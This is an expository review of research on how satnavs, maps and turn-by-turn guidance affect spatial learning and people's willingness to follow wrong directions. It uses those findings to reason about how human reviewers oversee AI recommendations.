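In *GPS and Road Map Navigation* (2010), Wessel, Ziemkiewicz and colleagues had 18 people drive two six-mile routes in Charlotte, North Carolina. Each person drove one route with a talking satnav and the other with a road map on which the researchers had highlighted the route. After each trip, the drivers drew the route from memory and listed things they had noticed along the way.

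| Average per driver | Road map | Satnav |
|---|---|---|
| Correct turns, road segments and road names in the drawing | 28.8 | 22.4 |
| Missing ones | 9.7 | 16.2 |
| Share of noticed things that they placed correctly | 94% | 85% |
| Share of noticed things that few others mentioned | 66% | 79% |
| Photographs recognised correctly | 6.0 | 5.8 |

Only three of the 18 drivers drew a more accurate map after using the satnav. But the drivers made more wrong turns with the road map. Those who made the most mistakes with it also tended to draw the best maps, probably because they had worked harder to figure out where they were.

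Drivers still recognised about as many photographs after using the satnav as without it, and the things they remembered were more varied. This fits the claim that directives free up attention for other things, although the drivers were worse at saying where those things were.

Drivers could study the road map before setting off, and it had the road names printed on it, but they had no time to review the satnav's route. These differences, rather than the driving itself, may explain part of the road map's advantage. When drivers wrote the trip down as a list of directions instead of drawing it, that advantage was no longer statistically significant.

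Ben-Elia (2021), in *An exploratory real-world wayfinding experiment*, compared Google Maps' turn-by-turn guidance with a paper map. Drivers used their own cars to reach a destination in an unfamiliar neighbourhood. On average, those with the paper map were better at judging directions and at recognising landmarks and the route. The difference was clearest for landmarks, where it was very large.

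This conflicts with the result from Charlotte, where drivers recognised scenes equally well with either aid. Results from simulator experiments are closer to Ben-Elia's. Burnett and Lee (2005) found that drivers remembered an area less well after voice guidance than after using a printed map. Topete and colleagues describe another simulator study, by Fenech and colleagues (2010), in which spoken directions made people worse at recognising scenes and slower at repeating the route. Wessel and colleagues think that simulated streets are easier to remember than real ones because they have few buildings and trees. But Ben-Elia's drivers were on real streets, so this can't fully explain the disagreement. Small samples or differences between the tests may explain the rest.

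### The same phone with and without instructions

Most of these experiments changed several things at once, because a paper map differs from a satnav in size, what it shows and how much it leaves to the user. In *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility*, Savino, de Bellis and colleagues (2026) kept more of these factors constant. They had 195 students in Melbourne walk about 1.5 kilometres with Google Maps on a phone. Some used turn-by-turn navigation, and others used the preview screen, which draws the same kind of route on the map but gives no instructions.

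| Average per walker | Turn-by-turn | Route preview |
|---|---|---|
| Times the walker left the route | 1.27 | 1.05 |
| Glances at the phone | 13.0 | 13.1 |
| Turns drawn correctly afterwards | 86% | 87% |
| Changes of direction drawn correctly afterwards | 81% | 84% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. This experiment, by far the largest, suggests that adding step-by-step instructions to a route on a phone does little further harm to what people learn.

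The study doesn't show that the instructions are harmless. It was large enough to detect only large effects, and detecting a medium one would have required 368 people. The students drew the route immediately after walking it and got most of the turns right with either aid, so the test left little room for one group to do better. The test also measured mainly route knowledge, so it could have missed a difference in survey knowledge like the one Clemenson and colleagues found.

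The preview is also less of an overview than it looks, because it shows the route to take as well as the area. The students in this experiment had to follow that route. A page of evidence with "approve" at the top has a similar problem, because it gives the overseer a conclusion along with the evidence.

The same researchers surveyed 222 people in the United States about the two modes. In familiar areas, 76% preferred the preview, but in unfamiliar ones 70% preferred turn-by-turn guidance. If turn-by-turn guidance reduces learning most for newcomers, people prefer it in the places where it most limits what they learn. New reviewers may make the same choice if they can pick how much the AI tells them.

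People learn something about a place by following a route on a screen. In *The development of landmark, route, and survey knowledge*, Ying, Hilton and colleagues (2025) had 45 people follow a line on a tablet map through part of Zurich on three days within a week. After the first walk, their average pointing error was 51 degrees, and they remembered which way they had gone at 54% of the landmarks, compared with 33% for guessing. By the third walk, the average error had fallen to 39 degrees, and they remembered the way at 67% of the landmarks.

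These people knew they would be tested on the buildings, and they walked back unaided each time, so ordinary users probably learn less. Brügger and colleagues cite work by Chrastil and Warren suggesting that people must intend to learn a route or layout to learn it fully. Most of the experiments on navigation aids tested people without warning. Directives might reduce learning less for an overseer who expects to need the knowledge later than they did for these walkers and drivers.

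### Lost decisions, divided attention or small screens

Researchers have three main explanations for the harm from navigation aids. One is the active learning hypothesis, which holds that people learn a layout by choosing their way through it, and that navigation aids remove those choices. Sugimoto and colleagues cite Bakdash and colleagues (2008) for the view that people need to make these decisions to learn the layout, and that controlling their own movements is not enough.

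Others blame divided attention, because people who keep looking at a device see less of the street. Topete and colleagues describe experiments by Gardony and colleagues in which a GPS-like aid in a virtual town left people worse at recalling landmarks, rebuilding a map and pointing. In an eye-tracking study by Hejtmánek and colleagues (2018), people who looked longer at such an aid learned less. But people who are bad at finding their way may look at the aid more, so this doesn't prove that looking at it made them learn less. Fenech and colleagues suggest that spoken directions can also make people overlook what is right in front of them.

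The remaining explanation is that small screens show an area in pieces that people never join together. Willis and colleagues (2009) found that people who learned an area from a mobile map estimated distances less accurately than people who used a paper map.

The experiments are easier to compare if one asks who chose the route and what else differed:

| Comparison | Who chose the route? | What else differed? | Result |
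|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow or route on a phone (Ishikawa and Takahashi) | Arrow users, and route users if they wished | Little | Similar memory for scenes |
| Map on paper or on a phone (Ishikawa and Takahashi) | Both groups | Size and detail | Better memory for scenes with paper |
| Route on paper or on a phone (Sugimoto and colleagues) | Neither group | Size, and the phone showed the walker's position | Better retracing after paper |
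| Sound or spoken turns (Clemenson and colleagues) | Sound users only | The sound indicated the goal's direction | Newcomers pointed better after the sound |
| Own landmarks or the app's (Brügger and colleagues) | Neither group | Typing, buzzing | Better retracing with own landmarks |
| Route with or without instructions (Savino and colleagues) | Neither group | Little | Similar sketches |

Small screens are a good explanation for the two comparisons between paper and phones. They can't explain why newcomers learned more from the sound than from spoken turns, since neither group had a map. They also can't explain the results from Zurich, where everyone had the same tablet.

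Divided attention fits the Zurich results quite well, because the people who kept checking their position remembered the route worst. It also fits the results for the arrow, which people looked at a lot but which did not improve their memory of scenes. It is a less convincing explanation for the sound, because someone listening to a continuous clip-clop is not obviously freer to look around than someone who hears an occasional "turn left".

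The best evidence that people learn less because they make fewer decisions is that newcomers pointed more accurately after following the sound. The arrow also let people choose their route but didn't improve their memory. This doesn't necessarily contradict the sound result, because the two experiments tested different things. People who choose streets by direction have a reason to think about where the goal lies, but no particular reason to remember shop fronts. People who used the arrow might have done better on a pointing test.

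The sound gave people extra information as well as a choice, so either could explain the difference in pointing. An experimenter could separate the two by adding the direction of the goal to the spoken turns, as in "turn left, and the volleyball court will be on your right". If newcomers then pointed as accurately as those who followed the sound, the original difference would be due to the missing information rather than the missing decisions.

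Spatial knowledge may decline for more than one reason. Brügger and colleagues report that Gardony and colleagues found a decline when people both made fewer decisions and paid less attention to their surroundings.

The best design for AI assistance depends largely on the cause. If small screens are the main problem, directives would do little harm to a clerk with a large monitor, though a chat window that shows one recommendation at a time might have a similar effect to a small screen. If the problem is divided attention, it may be enough to keep the AI's output out of the way while the clerk reads the documents. If the problem is lost decisions, neither a larger monitor nor less distraction will help, and the clerk has to make some of the decisions. If the problem is missing information, a directive that also explained how the relevant clauses fit together could teach the clerk as much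 as an overview.

The pointing results are the closest to what overseers need, and they favour the explanations that people learn less because decisions are made for them or because the instructions leave out information. Both explanations could plausibly apply to "approve the claim", which makes the decision for the clerk and doesn't explain how the policy works. The loss could even be greater than in navigation, because walkers who follow every instruction still see something of the streets, while a clerk can approve a claim without opening any documents.

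## What brain and long-term studies of navigators show

Most experiments on navigation aids test people within minutes of a single trip, so they can't show whether years of following instructions make people worse at learning new places when they later travel without help. If directives only leave gaps in what a clerk knows, a week of studying the policy can fill them, but that week will achieve less if directives also weaken the clerk's ability to learn.

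### Two ways to learn a maze

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes two strategies people use to navigate without an aid. With a *spatial memory strategy*, they learn where landmarks lie relative to one another and so build a cognitive map. This strategy depends on the *hippocampus*, a structure deep in each side of the brain that also supports memory for events. With a *stimulus-response strategy*, they learn what to do at particular points, such as turning left at the next corner. This strategy depends on the *caudate nucleus*, which people also use to learn habits such as riding a bicycle.

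The two strategies roughly match survey knowledge and route knowledge. They are separate enough that damage to the brain circuit for one impairs that kind of learning and spares the other. In several studies, damage to the hippocampus made stimulus-response learning easier, so the two systems may compete.

Dahmani and Bohbot used a computer maze that shows the difference. Twelve paths lead out from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. People see two neighbouring paths at a time and learn which one leads to a hidden object. They can remember that the object is slightly to the right of the pyramids, or that they should go left when they see the pyramids. Both methods work at first, but only the first still works when the researchers change the pairs. Path 3, for example, is on the left when paired with path 4 but on the right when paired with path 2, so "go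 left" now leads to an empty path. Such habits are quick and need little attention, but they are rigid.

Dahmani and Bohbot compare following GPS instructions to the stimulus-response strategy. The comparison is imperfect because a driver who hears each turn announced doesn't have to remember which way to turn at each corner, and so may learn neither a map of the area nor the habit of turning at particular corners.

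### Watching Soho from inside a scanner

Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) ran the brain study that people most often connect with satnavs, *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*. They gave 24 people material about Soho, a dense part of central London, to study for a week, then led them on a two-hour tour of its 26 streets and tested them along the way. The next day, each participant watched ten films of walks through Soho, along routes they had not taken, while a scanner measured their brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

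In five of the films, people had to navigate. They saw a photograph of a destination and, before each junction, pressed a button to show which way they thought was shortest. They were right about 80% of the time. The film then continued along a fixed route, which sometimes forced a detour. In the other five, the researchers told people not to navigate and told them which button to press.

Some streets connect to more streets than others, so the number of onward options changes when a walker turns a corner. The researchers tested whether activity in the back part of the right hippocampus was linked to this change. The link was statistically significant when people chose the way (*t* = 4.24) but not when they followed instructions (*t* = 1.17). With 24 people, the threshold for significance is a *t* value of about 2.1. The difference between the two conditions was also significant.

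People who had learned Soho seem to have been recalling its streets rather than seeing them in the films. They could reliably tell whether the number of connecting streets had changed, while newcomers who watched the films without having studied the area could not.

The *t* values describe how closely hippocampal activity followed one property of the streets, not how much activity there was. The experiment therefore doesn't show that satnavs "switch off" the hippocampus, which could be just as active with something else, such as remembering a shop. Dahmani and Bohbot describe the study as finding less hippocampal activity in people who received instructions, but these figures don't support that claim.

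The participants didn't use a satnav, either. A driver with a satnav wants to reach a destination and is free to think about where it is, whereas these people were told not to navigate. The experiment also provides no evidence about harm, because it took place in one session and didn't test what anyone remembered afterwards. Brain activity can be low during a task without the brain being harmed. Years of relying on a satnav might have an effect, but a scan during one session couldn't reveal it.

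The people in the scanner knew Soho well enough to think about other routes, yet their brain activity showed no sign that they kept track of the options when someone else made the choice. This matters for oversight because it fits the worry that a clerk who reads "approve the claim" may never think of other options. But unlike the people in the scanner, a clerk whose job is to check the recommendation has a reason to think about alternatives.

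The results from the front of the brain may carry over to other tasks better than those from the hippocampus. Activity in the sides of the prefrontal cortex rose with the number of paths people had to consider beyond the next junction when the film took an unexpected turn and they had to plan again, but not when they followed instructions. Javadi and colleagues expect the same regions to be active in other tasks where people search through a tree of possible decisions, which could include choosing among ways to change a database. But the statistical threshold for this result was less strict than for the main hippocampal one, and the experiment tested only navigation.

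### Taxi drivers, bus drivers and trainees

The best-known evidence that navigating can change the brain comes from studies of London's taxi drivers. To get a licence, drivers must learn "the Knowledge", which covers roughly 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station and thousands of places of interest.

Maguire, Woollett and Spiers compared licensed taxi drivers with London bus drivers in 2006. Bus drivers spend as much time driving but follow regular routes, as Clark, Monk and colleagues point out in *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* (2020). The taxi drivers had more grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, in the back of the hippocampus and less in the front. Both differences were larger in those who had driven taxis for longer. Taxi drivers also knew more about where London's landmarks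 are relative to one another.

Taxi and bus drivers both drive through heavy traffic all day, so driving alone can't explain the difference between them. Comparing them is close to comparing survey knowledge with route knowledge. Taxi drivers differ in much the same way from doctors and other healthy people, so they are probably the unusual group, and the bus drivers are probably ordinary. The comparison therefore doesn't show that fixed routes shrink the hippocampus. Bus drivers also differ from satnav users, because they have to remember their routes.

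A comparison at one point in time cannot show whether learning the Knowledge changes the brain or whether people with a suitable brain become taxi drivers. To find out, Woollett and Maguire scanned 79 trainees at the start of their training and invited them back three to four years later (*Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, 2011). They also followed 31 men who were not training.

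| | Qualified | Did not qualify | Not training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scanned twice | 39 | 20 | 31 |
| Training per week | 35 hours | 17 hours | none |
| Difference from the other groups at the start | None found | None found | None found |
| Change in the back of the hippocampus | Grew | None found | None found |
| Judging distances between London landmarks afterwards | Better than those not training | Better than those not training | |

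The three groups had similar brain structure, memory and intelligence at the start. By the end, the back of the hippocampus had grown in the trainees who qualified. This is strong evidence that learning a very large layout can change an adult's brain.

The study is weaker evidence that anyone could achieve the same. The men chose how hard to study, and those who qualified had put in twice as many hours a week as those who didn't. Woollett and Maguire also suggest that the men who qualified may have been genetically predisposed to brain changes from learning, which the first scan would not have shown.

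The trainees who failed also became better than the untrained men at judging which of two landmarks was closer to a third, although scans found no growth in their brains. People can evidently gain some useful survey knowledge without a brain change large enough to show on a scan. Overseers need the knowledge itself, so testing it directly will be more informative than a scan.

Learning to navigate a city appears to weaken some other kinds of memory in taxi drivers. An earlier study, *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (Woollett and Maguire, 2009), compared 20 taxi drivers with 20 other men on a long series of memory tests. The taxi drivers recognised single words and pictures as well as the others, but were worse at learning new pairs of words. They also took longer to learn where 16 objects belonged on a board and remembered fewer of the positions half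 an hour later. In the study of trainees, those who qualified were worse afterwards than the untrained men at redrawing a complicated figure from memory, which suggests that the training contributed to the drivers' weaker memory.

Retired taxi drivers show the opposite pattern in both brain and memory, so the changes may reverse once people stop using what they learned. All of this evidence comes from people who memorised a city over several years, so it is weak grounds for warning an insurer that clerks who know the policy well will struggle to learn anything else.

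### Hippocampal size in ordinary people

For most people, a bigger hippocampus doesn't seem to mean better navigation, though the taxi studies encourage that idea. Clark and colleagues, who include Maguire, scanned 217 adults aged 20 to 41, leaving out taxi drivers, pilots, ships' navigators and keen orienteers. The navigation tests included recognising scenes, judging distances between places, remembering a route and sketching a map.

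Scores varied widely, but the researchers found no reliable link between them and the volume of the hippocampus. They tested the whole hippocampus, its front, its back and the ratio between the two. They also analysed men and women separately, and compared roughly the top and bottom tenths of performers. One small cluster at the edge of the hippocampus seemed to be linked to better route knowledge, but the result disappeared after a correction for searching the whole hippocampus, and the cluster's centre lay outside the hippocampus.

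Some earlier studies found links, but most had only 20 to 30 participants, and they disagreed about which part of the hippocampus mattered. An earlier study of 90 people found no link, and neither did the larger study by Clark and colleagues.

These findings don't support the popular argument that satnavs leave the hippocampus idle, which shrinks it and makes people more likely to get lost. The Soho experiment doesn't establish that satnavs leave the hippocampus idle. The taxi studies found growth after exceptional learning, but none tested whether ordinary satnav use causes shrinkage. In the best sample of ordinary adults, people with a smaller hippocampus weren't worse at navigating. Satnavs may still weaken people's navigation over the years, but the evidence for that has to come from tests of how well their users navigate.

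### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot looked for such evidence by testing 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. An interviewer helped each person estimate how many hours they had used GPS in their life. Everyone then learned two computer mazes without aid.

One was the maze with twelve paths, and the other had eight, four of which were open at first. People collected an object from each open path, then had to find the remaining objects when all eight paths were open. Later, a wall hid the landscape, which tested how much people had relied on landmarks. At the end, they drew a map of the maze and explained how they had solved it.

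The table shows how GPS use correlated with each measure. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The right-hand column covers 13 people who returned about three years later, and shows how their GPS hours since the first visit correlated with the change in their scores. An asterisk marks a result that Dahmani and Bohbot counted as significant.

| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours (50 people) | GPS hours between visits (13 people) |
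|---|---|---|
| Twelve paths: attempts needed to learn | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Twelve paths: score on first test with new pairs | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| Twelve paths: score on second test with new pairs | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Twelve paths: both tests together | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Eight paths: attempts needed to learn | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Eight paths: errors while learning | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Eight paths: errors with landmarks hidden | 0.04 | 0.02 |
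| Eight paths: map drawn from memory | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Eight paths: use of a spatial strategy | −0.20* | −0.27 |
| Eight paths: landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Eight paths: landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |

Heavier users learned both mazes about as quickly as lighter users and made no more errors while learning the second one, but they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. If this difference is real, good performance on a familiar task could hide the loss.

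The correlations are small, however. If the true correlation is −0.2, the heavier GPS user of two people picked at random will have the worse score about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. GPS hours would account for only about 4% of the variation in scores.

These correlations are also uncertain. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant on the usual two-sided test, and none of the correlations with lifetime hours does. Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided tests because they had predicted the direction of the effect. They also compared the 11 measures with two questionnaires, one on how often people relied on GPS and one on how dependent they felt. Each questionnaire gave two significant results out of 11. They argue that their resampling method corrects for running so many tests, which is doubtful when each correlation gets its own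 interval.

The three-year follow-up has the advantage of measuring change in the same people, but it wasn't part of the original plan and included only 13 people, because most of the 50 had moved away or couldn't be reached. With so few people, even a correlation of −0.68 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10. The two columns also differ on the twelve-path maze. GPS use went with worse scores on only the first test among the 50 people, and on only the second among the 13. Only poorer maps and less use of landmarks appear in both columns. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small group, though they still think GPS probably caused the decline.

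### Larger samples and pooled results

*Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) had far more participants, more than 800 adults in the United States, and found no link between reliance on GPS and navigation performance. Participants played Sea Hero Quest, a phone game that researchers designed to test navigation. Players study a map, close it, and then steer a boat to several places in a fixed order, with better scores for shorter journeys. In earlier research, performance on levels like these predicted how well people found their way around London and Paris.

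The players also answered nearly the same questions about relying on GPS that Dahmani and Bohbot had used. Their answers were almost unrelated to their scores. With so many people, a correlation of 0.2 would have been very hard to miss. In some versions of the analysis, the relationship seemed to differ very slightly between men and women.

The two studies may not conflict, because they tested different abilities. Sea Hero Quest gives people a map and tests whether they can remember and use it. The Montreal mazes gave people no map and tested what they worked out from their surroundings. So heavy GPS users may be as good as anyone at using an overview, but slightly worse at building their own. If overseers are similar, those who have relied on directives for years might still do well when given a good overview. This is a guess, and a simpler explanation is that the Montreal study, which was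 small, found an effect that isn't real.

*GPS use and navigation ability*, a 2024 paper by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, reviewed 23 studies. Of these, 18 had enough data to include in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate.

| What the studies measured | Average correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
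| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Success in finding the way | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The average of −0.18 includes both experiments in which people used GPS for a single trip and studies of people's everyday habits. It therefore doesn't estimate the effect of years of use, and it supports the Montreal result less than it first appears to. The figure for finding the way has a similar problem because most of those experiments tested people while they were using GPS, which can help someone arrive without changing how well they navigate unaided. Miola and colleagues also judged that more than two-thirds of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

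The results differed by type of study, and that difference is more informative than the averages. Six experiments compared learning with GPS to learning with another aid or none. Two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they did better on at least one measure, and two found no difference. In one of the two experiments that favoured GPS, people could still use it during the test. By contrast, all five studies that correlated how much people used GPS with their knowledge found that heavier users knew less.

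One would expect this if GPS does harm only after years of use, because short experiments would miss most of the effect. One would also expect it if GPS does no lasting harm and people who are bad at learning layouts choose to use it more.

### Do poor navigators use GPS more?

Dahmani and Bohbot considered *reverse causation*, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. They reasoned that if people used GPS to make up for poor navigation, those with a poor sense of direction should have used it for more hours. They asked participants to rate their own sense of direction and found almost no correlation between the ratings and lifetime hours of GPS use (0.07). They concluded that GPS use probably came first.

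The argument depends on people knowing how good they are at navigating. In the same study, self-rated sense of direction was not significantly related to performance in the eight-path maze. In the twelve-path maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the second test with new pairs. If the ratings are such a poor measure of spatial memory, the lack of a link between them and GPS hours doesn't rule out that people with weak spatial memory use GPS more. Someone who pays little attention to their surroundings might leave the GPS on and notice few landmarks without thinking of themselves as a poor navigator.

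The check is even weaker for the 13 people who returned. The correlation between GPS hours and the change in self-rated sense of direction was 0.29, but the confidence interval ran from −0.92 to 0.98, nearly the full range of possible values.

The results also depend on how researchers ask about GPS. Topete and colleagues had 61 students follow set routes through a virtual campus, then point to its buildings and place them on a map. Students who said they were more dependent on GPS did worse (a correlation of −0.34). But "dependence" meant how much they felt they needed GPS, and people who find it hard to learn a layout have good reason to feel they need it. In the Montreal study, people who felt more dependent on GPS also rated their sense of direction much lower (−0.58), but people with more hours of use did not.

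Topete and colleagues also asked how often the students used particular functions. The correlation with layout learning was −0.23 for turn-by-turn directions and 0.01 for looking at the whole route before setting off. Neither correlation was significant, and with 61 people the gap between them could easily be chance, although it is in the direction that supporters of overviews would predict. Even a real gap might only mean that weaker navigators prefer to hear each turn.

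The best evidence on the other side may be a study by Ishikawa that Topete and colleagues describe. People who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently and remembered routes less well, even after Ishikawa allowed for their self-rated sense of direction and for spatial skills such as mentally rotating objects. This makes reverse causation less likely, because the people being compared seem to have had similar abilities. But the navigation test had only three trials, so it wasn't very reliable, and people can differ in ways that the other tests miss.

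Poor navigation skills may be both a cause and a result of GPS use. Miola and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at learning layouts use GPS more, practice less and become even worse. Overseers who can choose their form of AI help could fall into the same cycle by relying on directives.

A study of older drivers shows why confidence and ability need separate measures. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) studied 895 drivers aged 65 and over, about 82% of whom used GPS. More frequent users rated their ability to orient themselves lower, but they did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory. People who used GPS even on familiar routes had slightly better orientation scores than people who never used it, though the difference could be due to chance.

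Morrissey and colleagues suggest that many of these people learned to navigate before GPS became common, so the result may not apply to people who have never driven without it. Professionals who trained before AI could differ in a similar way from those who trained with it.

Among the older drivers who did poorly on an orientation test, GPS users drove about 6,400 miles a year and non-users about 5,000. GPS may have given some of them the confidence to keep driving, which would be a large benefit compared with a small loss of spatial memory. But the cause could again run the other way, since people who drive more have more reason to use GPS.

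To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign people to use GPS or go without it, for long enough for any effect to appear. According to the review by Miola and colleagues, Fajnerová and colleagues came closest in 2018. They had people use smart glasses with GPS for about three hours a week over three months, and compared them with people without such an aid. The glasses had no measurable effect on how well people estimated directions or found their way afterwards. However, Miola and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias, and three months is short compared with the years of driving that the Montreal participants had to add up.

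## Whether people catch wrong guidance from navigation aids and automation

Knowing more about a place or a policy improves oversight only if it leads people to reject bad guidance. Most experiments on what navigators learn can't show whether it does, because the guidance in them was correct. To test this, researchers need to give people guidance with known errors and count how often they follow the errors.

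### A GPS that is wrong half the time

In *Feedback and Direction Sources Influence Navigation Decision Making on Experienced Routes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019), 53 students each tried to learn six simulated driving routes. The screen showed plain roads from above, with trees but no landmarks, so students had only the turns to remember. They travelled each route three times while an experimenter told them where to turn, and then said whether they had learned it. Fifty said they had learned the routes with six intersections, and 43 said they had learned those with ten.

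The students then travelled the route again with a simulated GPS, which showed the correct direction at half the intersections and a wrong one at the other half. After each choice, about half of the students saw the car turn the correct way, whichever way they had chosen, so they could tell whether they had been right. The others saw only the next stretch of road, which looked much like the last one.

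In two further experiments, other students heard a recorded voice instead of seeing a GPS. The researchers told them that the voice belonged to a stranger, in one experiment, or a friend, in the other, who had already finished the study. These students got no directions at half the intersections, and their choices there show how well they knew the routes. The table gives the share of intersections where students chose the right way.

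| Source of directions | No feedback: directions right | No feedback: directions wrong | No feedback: no directions | Feedback: directions right | Feedback: directions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 87% | 52% | | 70% | 69% |
| Stranger | 72% | 64% | 83% | 73% | 74% |
| Friend | 88% | 73% | 82% | 69% | 72% |

Without feedback, students were right only 52% of the time when the GPS was wrong. They also took longer to choose (0.91 seconds, compared with 0.76 when the GPS was right), so at least some probably noticed that the GPS conflicted with what they remembered.

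A rough calculation suggests that students often followed wrong GPS directions at turns they knew. Students with no directions were right about 83% of the time. Each intersection offered two or three ways to go, so guessing would succeed a little over 40% of the time, and a score of 83% means that students knew about 70% of the turns. If students with wrong directions had relied on their own knowledge at those turns and followed the GPS everywhere else, they would still have been right about 70% of the time. They were right 52% of the time, which implies that they went the wrong way at a quarter or more of the turns they knew. The estimate compares different groups of students and treats every turn as either known or unknown, so it could be well off. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that knowledge alone protects people from wrong guidance.

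Students with feedback caught 69% of the GPS's wrong directions, compared with 52% for students without feedback, but they also overrode 30% of its correct directions, compared with 13%. Overall accuracy was just under 70% in both groups, and students with feedback were no better at telling right directions from wrong ones. They chose correctly about as often when the GPS was wrong as when it was right, so they seem to have discovered that it was unreliable and stopped using it.

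That was a sensible response to a GPS that was wrong half the time. If the GPS had been wrong at only one intersection in 20, the same behaviour would have roughly doubled the students' errors, from about 15% to 30%. Feedback would then presumably have taught them to trust the GPS. The experiment is therefore evidence that feedback helps people learn how much to rely on a source, but not that it helps them spot the particular cases where a fairly good source is wrong.

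Feedback may also have made people careless. In the experiment with friends, students who got feedback answered faster but were right less often overall (71%, compared with 81%). A wrong turn had no consequences for them because the screen corrected it immediately.

Students resisted wrong directions more often when they came from a friend than when they came from the GPS. Li and colleagues suggest that people think harder about what a friend tells them, and the students did take longer to decide with the friend's directions. However, the friend's directions were spoken and came at only half the intersections, while the GPS directions appeared on the screen at every one, so the difference may have little to do with who gave the directions.

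Even correct directions from a stranger lowered accuracy, from 83% to 72%. But correct directions from a friend did no measurable harm, and few real navigation aids are wrong half the time, so the researchers go too far in concluding that people who have learned a route are better off with no guidance at all.

The experiment has two other limitations. The researchers took students' word that they had learned the routes, and the bare roads gave students little else to guide them. Students also depended more on the GPS on longer routes. Wrong directions lowered accuracy by 23 points on routes with ten intersections and by 14 points on routes with six, which suggests that people defer to guidance more easily when their own knowledge is weak.

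Many overseers of AI are like the students without feedback, because they may never learn that they approved something wrong. Planted errors could provide some of that feedback if managers tell reviewers which ones they missed.

### Directions that contradict themselves

People can notice that two parts of a direction can't both be right without knowing the area. *Where did it come from, where do you go?* (Brunyé, Gagnon and colleagues, 2014) studied what people do next. Students read a direction such as "take a left at the bowling alley", then saw a simple map with a side street on each side. In half of the 64 trials, the bowling alley stood at the right-hand turn. The students had to choose one of the two streets.

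The students clearly noticed the conflicts, taking about twice as long to answer as when the direction made sense. How they resolved a conflict depended on where they thought the direction came from. Each row below is a separate experiment with 60 students.

| Source of the direction | Followed the turn | Followed the landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 49% | 51% |
| GPS | 60% | 40% |
| A person | 22% | 78% |

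The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the gap between GPS and a person is much too large for that. Several students explained that people easily confuse left and right but are less likely to misremember a landmark. They were using what they knew about how each source goes wrong. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should have this kind of knowledge about the system they oversee. The experiment can't show whether this knowledge made the students more accurate, because the conflicting directions had no right answer.

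The researchers also described some of the GPS devices as untested first versions and others as fourth versions with proven accuracy. These descriptions made almost no difference to students' choices, nor did describing a person as a visitor or a lifelong resident. Brunyé and colleagues found this surprising, but students couldn't work out from a low reliability rating which half of the direction was wrong. A warning that the device's landmarks were ten years out of date might have had a much larger effect.

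The same could be true of warnings about AI. An engineer learns something about where to look for errors from a list of the repositories a coding agent searched, but not from a warning that the agent "can make mistakes".

The experiment also suggests an easy way to improve directives, which is to add a detail that people can check. "Turn left at the bowling alley" can conflict with the map in a way that "turn left" can't. Similarly, "approve the claim, because the pipe burst on 3 March" gives the clerk a date to compare with the plumber's invoice. This works only if the AI's mistake affects either the instruction or the added detail, but not both. An AI that has confused two claimants may take the recommendation, the date and the reason from the same wrong file.

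### Serious incidents in the news

In experiments, following a wrong direction usually has only minor consequences. In *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) looked at cases where the consequences were serious. They searched a news database for English-language reports from 2010 onwards and found 158 separate incidents involving navigation devices or map apps, in which 52 people died. Ninety of the incidents were crashes, 31 left people stranded or stuck, and 25 were long detours. One group of skiers heading for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, ended up in Plagne, 715 kilometres away.

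The researchers could identify what had gone wrong with the technology in about 120 cases:

| Problem | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Details of the road missing or wrong, such as its surface, width or height limit | 64 |
| Instructions or display unclear or too simple for the place | 18 |
| Unsuitable route, or a choice of routes without enough information | 18 |
| Wrong destination chosen from similar names | 8 |
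| Destination marked in the wrong spot | 7 |
| Roads or other features missing or wrong | 5 |

More than half of these problems were missing or incorrect details about the road. The road usually existed and was on the map, but the device had no record that it was a dirt track or ran under a low bridge. Drivers can't spot such an omission on the screen, but they can often see the track or bridge through the windscreen, so many of them had evidence independent of the device. Crashes into buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges made up 42% of crashes in the sample, compared with less than 2% in US police data.

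Other drivers had much less evidence that their device was wrong. One man was driving at night when his device told him to turn right, at a spot where a motorway ramp ran beside a railway line. He turned onto the railway and drove about ten kilometres, then jumped out before a train destroyed the car. Lin and colleagues think a common feature of navigation software probably contributed. Satellite positions are slightly inaccurate, so the software moves the car's marker to the nearest road. The map would then have shown the car on the road while it was on the tracks. A driver who checked the spoken instruction against the map would have found that they agreed, because both came from the same system.

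A Canadian couple in Nevada had a choice of routes and picked the "shortest path", which included a road that got little maintenance. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. Offering several options doesn't help much if the information needed to rule one out is missing.

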